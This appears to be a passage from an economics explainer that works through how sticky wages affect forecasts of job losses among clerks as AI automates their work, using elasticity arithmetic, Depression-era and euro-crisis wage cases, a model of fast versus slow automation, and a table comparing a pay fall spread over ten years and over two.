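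Suppose employers want 25% fewer clerks at current pay. With the elasticities from the original example (1 for demand and 0.25 for supply), clerks' pay has to fall by 20% and employment by 5%. If clerks can easily move to other work, so that the supply elasticity is 2, pay has to fall by only about 8%, and employment falls by 17%. A two-year pay freeze at 3% inflation achieves most of that 8% fall in real terms, so rigidity causes few extra job losses. Many clerks still leave the occupation, but they leave because they have other work to go to.

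Böhm and colleagues also found that automation tends to hit similar jobs at the same time. A clerk might normally become a payroll assistant, but that is little help if AI lowers demand for payroll assistants too. Estimates based on how easily people changed occupation in the past may therefore overstate how easily they can do so when AI replaces their work, and pay may have to fall further than those estimates imply.

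The model projects rising employment in IT and construction, rising wages in health and education, and falling wages for manufacturing workers, accountants and auditors. The IT projection already looks doubtful for the United States, where employment in computer systems design has fallen since late 2022. The model lets wages adjust to supply and demand, so the falls in pay it projects may take longer in practice.

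### How long pay can stay too high

Employers have made large pay cuts in severe downturns, but often only after a delay. In November 1929, President Herbert Hoover urged leading US employers not to cut wages, and many large firms did not do so until US Steel cut its rates by 10% in autumn 1931. Average factory pay fell from about 56 cents an hour in 1929 to 55 cents in 1930, 51 cents in 1931 and 44 cents in 1932, according to official figures.

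Consumer prices fell by about 11% between 1929 and 1931, slightly more than hourly pay. Real pay therefore rose a little for people who still had factory jobs, while unemployment rose from about 3% to about 16%. Average pay may hide some of the cuts, since firms often laid off lower-paid workers first, which raised the average for those who remained.

Wages also adjusted slowly in parts of the euro area after 2010. Spanish unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013, yet collective agreements still granted average rises of about 2% in 2011 and 0.5% in 2013. The Greek government cut the minimum wage by 22% in February 2012, and by 32% for workers under 25, but this came nearly two years after the country's first bailout, when more than a fifth of the workforce was already unemployed.

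These cases suggest that wages can hold up for about two years even when demand collapses, and for longer where contracts or laws protect them. They are an imperfect guide to AI because those employers could justify pay cuts by pointing to an obvious crisis, which a profitable firm that uses AI can't do. But they also had a reason to delay cuts, since they could hope that demand would return.

### Why a fast transition can cost more

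Rapid adoption can do lasting harm even if wages are flexible. Levy Yeyati models a faster and a slower route to the same final level of automation. On the faster route, more displaced workers leave the labour force because they have to wait longer to retrain. Those who do retrain also enter their new jobs over a shorter period, which temporarily lowers pay there.

Comparing pay alone can give a misleading picture of which route is better. The model's formula implies that, without productivity gains in the jobs that absorb displaced workers, pay in those jobs ends about 22% lower on the slower route and 18% lower on the faster one. Pay is higher on the faster route only because more people have given up on working. In an earlier version of the paper, Levy Yeyati warns that wage statistics could make such an outcome look beneficial.

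Faster adoption also brings AI's benefits sooner. For it to do more good than harm, AI must eventually raise labour productivity by at least 12.0% if only market output counts, or by 7.2% if people's time outside the labour force also has value. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with gains of about 4% and 9%, based on OECD scenarios. Of the two, only the 9% gain would justify faster adoption, and only if time outside the labour force is counted.

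Employers may automate sooner than would be best for society because they don't bear all of these costs. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs other people in the retraining queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, falling to 0.46 years five years later. Doubling the capacity to retrain workers lowers the cost at the peak to 0.31 years.

The required productivity gain depends heavily on how much work AI eventually takes over. It is 7.2% if AI takes over 35% of tasks, as Levy Yeyati assumes, but 3.8% if AI takes over 25%. The model doesn't include rigid pay, which could lengthen the queue by reducing hiring in the jobs that displaced workers move to.

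### A 20% fall over ten years and over two

A forecaster can allow for rigidity by adding a rule about how fast pay can fall. If employers never cut money wages but can freeze them, the rule is:

real pay this year = the higher of the market-clearing real wage and last year's real pay ÷ (1 + inflation)

Suppose employers want 750 clerks instead of 1,000 at current pay, and the market-clearing wage falls by 20%, from $50,000 to $40,000 in today's money. The fall is steady and takes either ten years or two, with inflation at 3%. If pay were fully flexible, 950 clerks would have jobs at the end in both cases. The table shows what happens under the rule, using the two leaving rates from the earlier discussion of attrition.

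| At the end of the period | Fall over ten years | Fall over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Money pay | $53,800 | $50,000 |
| Real pay | $40,000 | $47,100 |
| Clerks employed | 950 | 807 |
| Average hires a year if 15% leave | 142 | 47 |
| Total layoffs if 15% leave | 0 | 0 |
| Average hires a year if 7.6% leave | 69 | 0 |
| Total layoffs if 7.6% leave | 0 | 48 |

Over ten years, the original forecast needs no correction. Clerks get rises of between 0.5% and 0.9% a year, which is less than inflation, so their real pay falls by 20% without any cut in nominal pay. Employers keep hiring at nearly the normal rate.

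Over two years, a complete pay freeze lowers real pay by only 5.7%, so about 143 jobs disappear that flexible pay would have saved. If 15% of clerks leave each year, employers can avoid layoffs by hiring only about a third of the people they would need to keep the workforce at 1,000. If only 7.6% leave each year, employers stop hiring and still lay off about 48 clerks.

If the freeze continued and demand fell no further, real pay would reach $40,000 about seven and a half years after the start, and employment would return to 950. But employers who have already paid to set up AI may not want people back at that wage. In that case, a forecast that only delayed the 20% fall would miss a lasting loss of jobs.

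The ten-year result depends on inflation. At 1% inflation, a ten-year freeze lowers real pay by only 9.5%, and about 845 clerks still have jobs at the end instead of 950. If clerks insist on rises that match the cost of living, employment falls to 750 no matter how slowly AI spreads.

The two-year result assumes that employers never cut pay. A single 10% cut like the one at US Steel, made by the end of the second year, would lower real pay by about 15% and raise employment from 807 to about 902. A forecaster who thinks such cuts are likely should expect a larger fall in pay and fewer lost jobs.

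Lower starting pay could prevent even more of the losses. Suppose 15% of clerks leave each year, current staff have their pay frozen, and by the end of the second year all recruits earn $40,000 in today's money. Employers could then have 950 clerks, and average real pay would be about 9% lower than at the start. But current staff would cost $7,100 a year more than recruits. That exceeds the $6,000 a year it cost to replace a clerk in the earlier insider example, so some employers might replace current staff. Evidence from job advertisements also suggests that starting pay rarely falls this freely.

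The number of lost jobs also depends on how strongly employers respond to lower pay. The example assumes that they want 1% more clerks for each 1% fall in pay. If they want only 0.3% more, an 11% fall in demand is enough to lower the market-clearing wage by 20%. Freezing pay for two years then leaves about 907 clerks in work, only 43 fewer than with flexible pay. Because the same wage forecast can imply very different job losses, a forecaster has to estimate this response before predicting how many jobs will be lost to rigidity.
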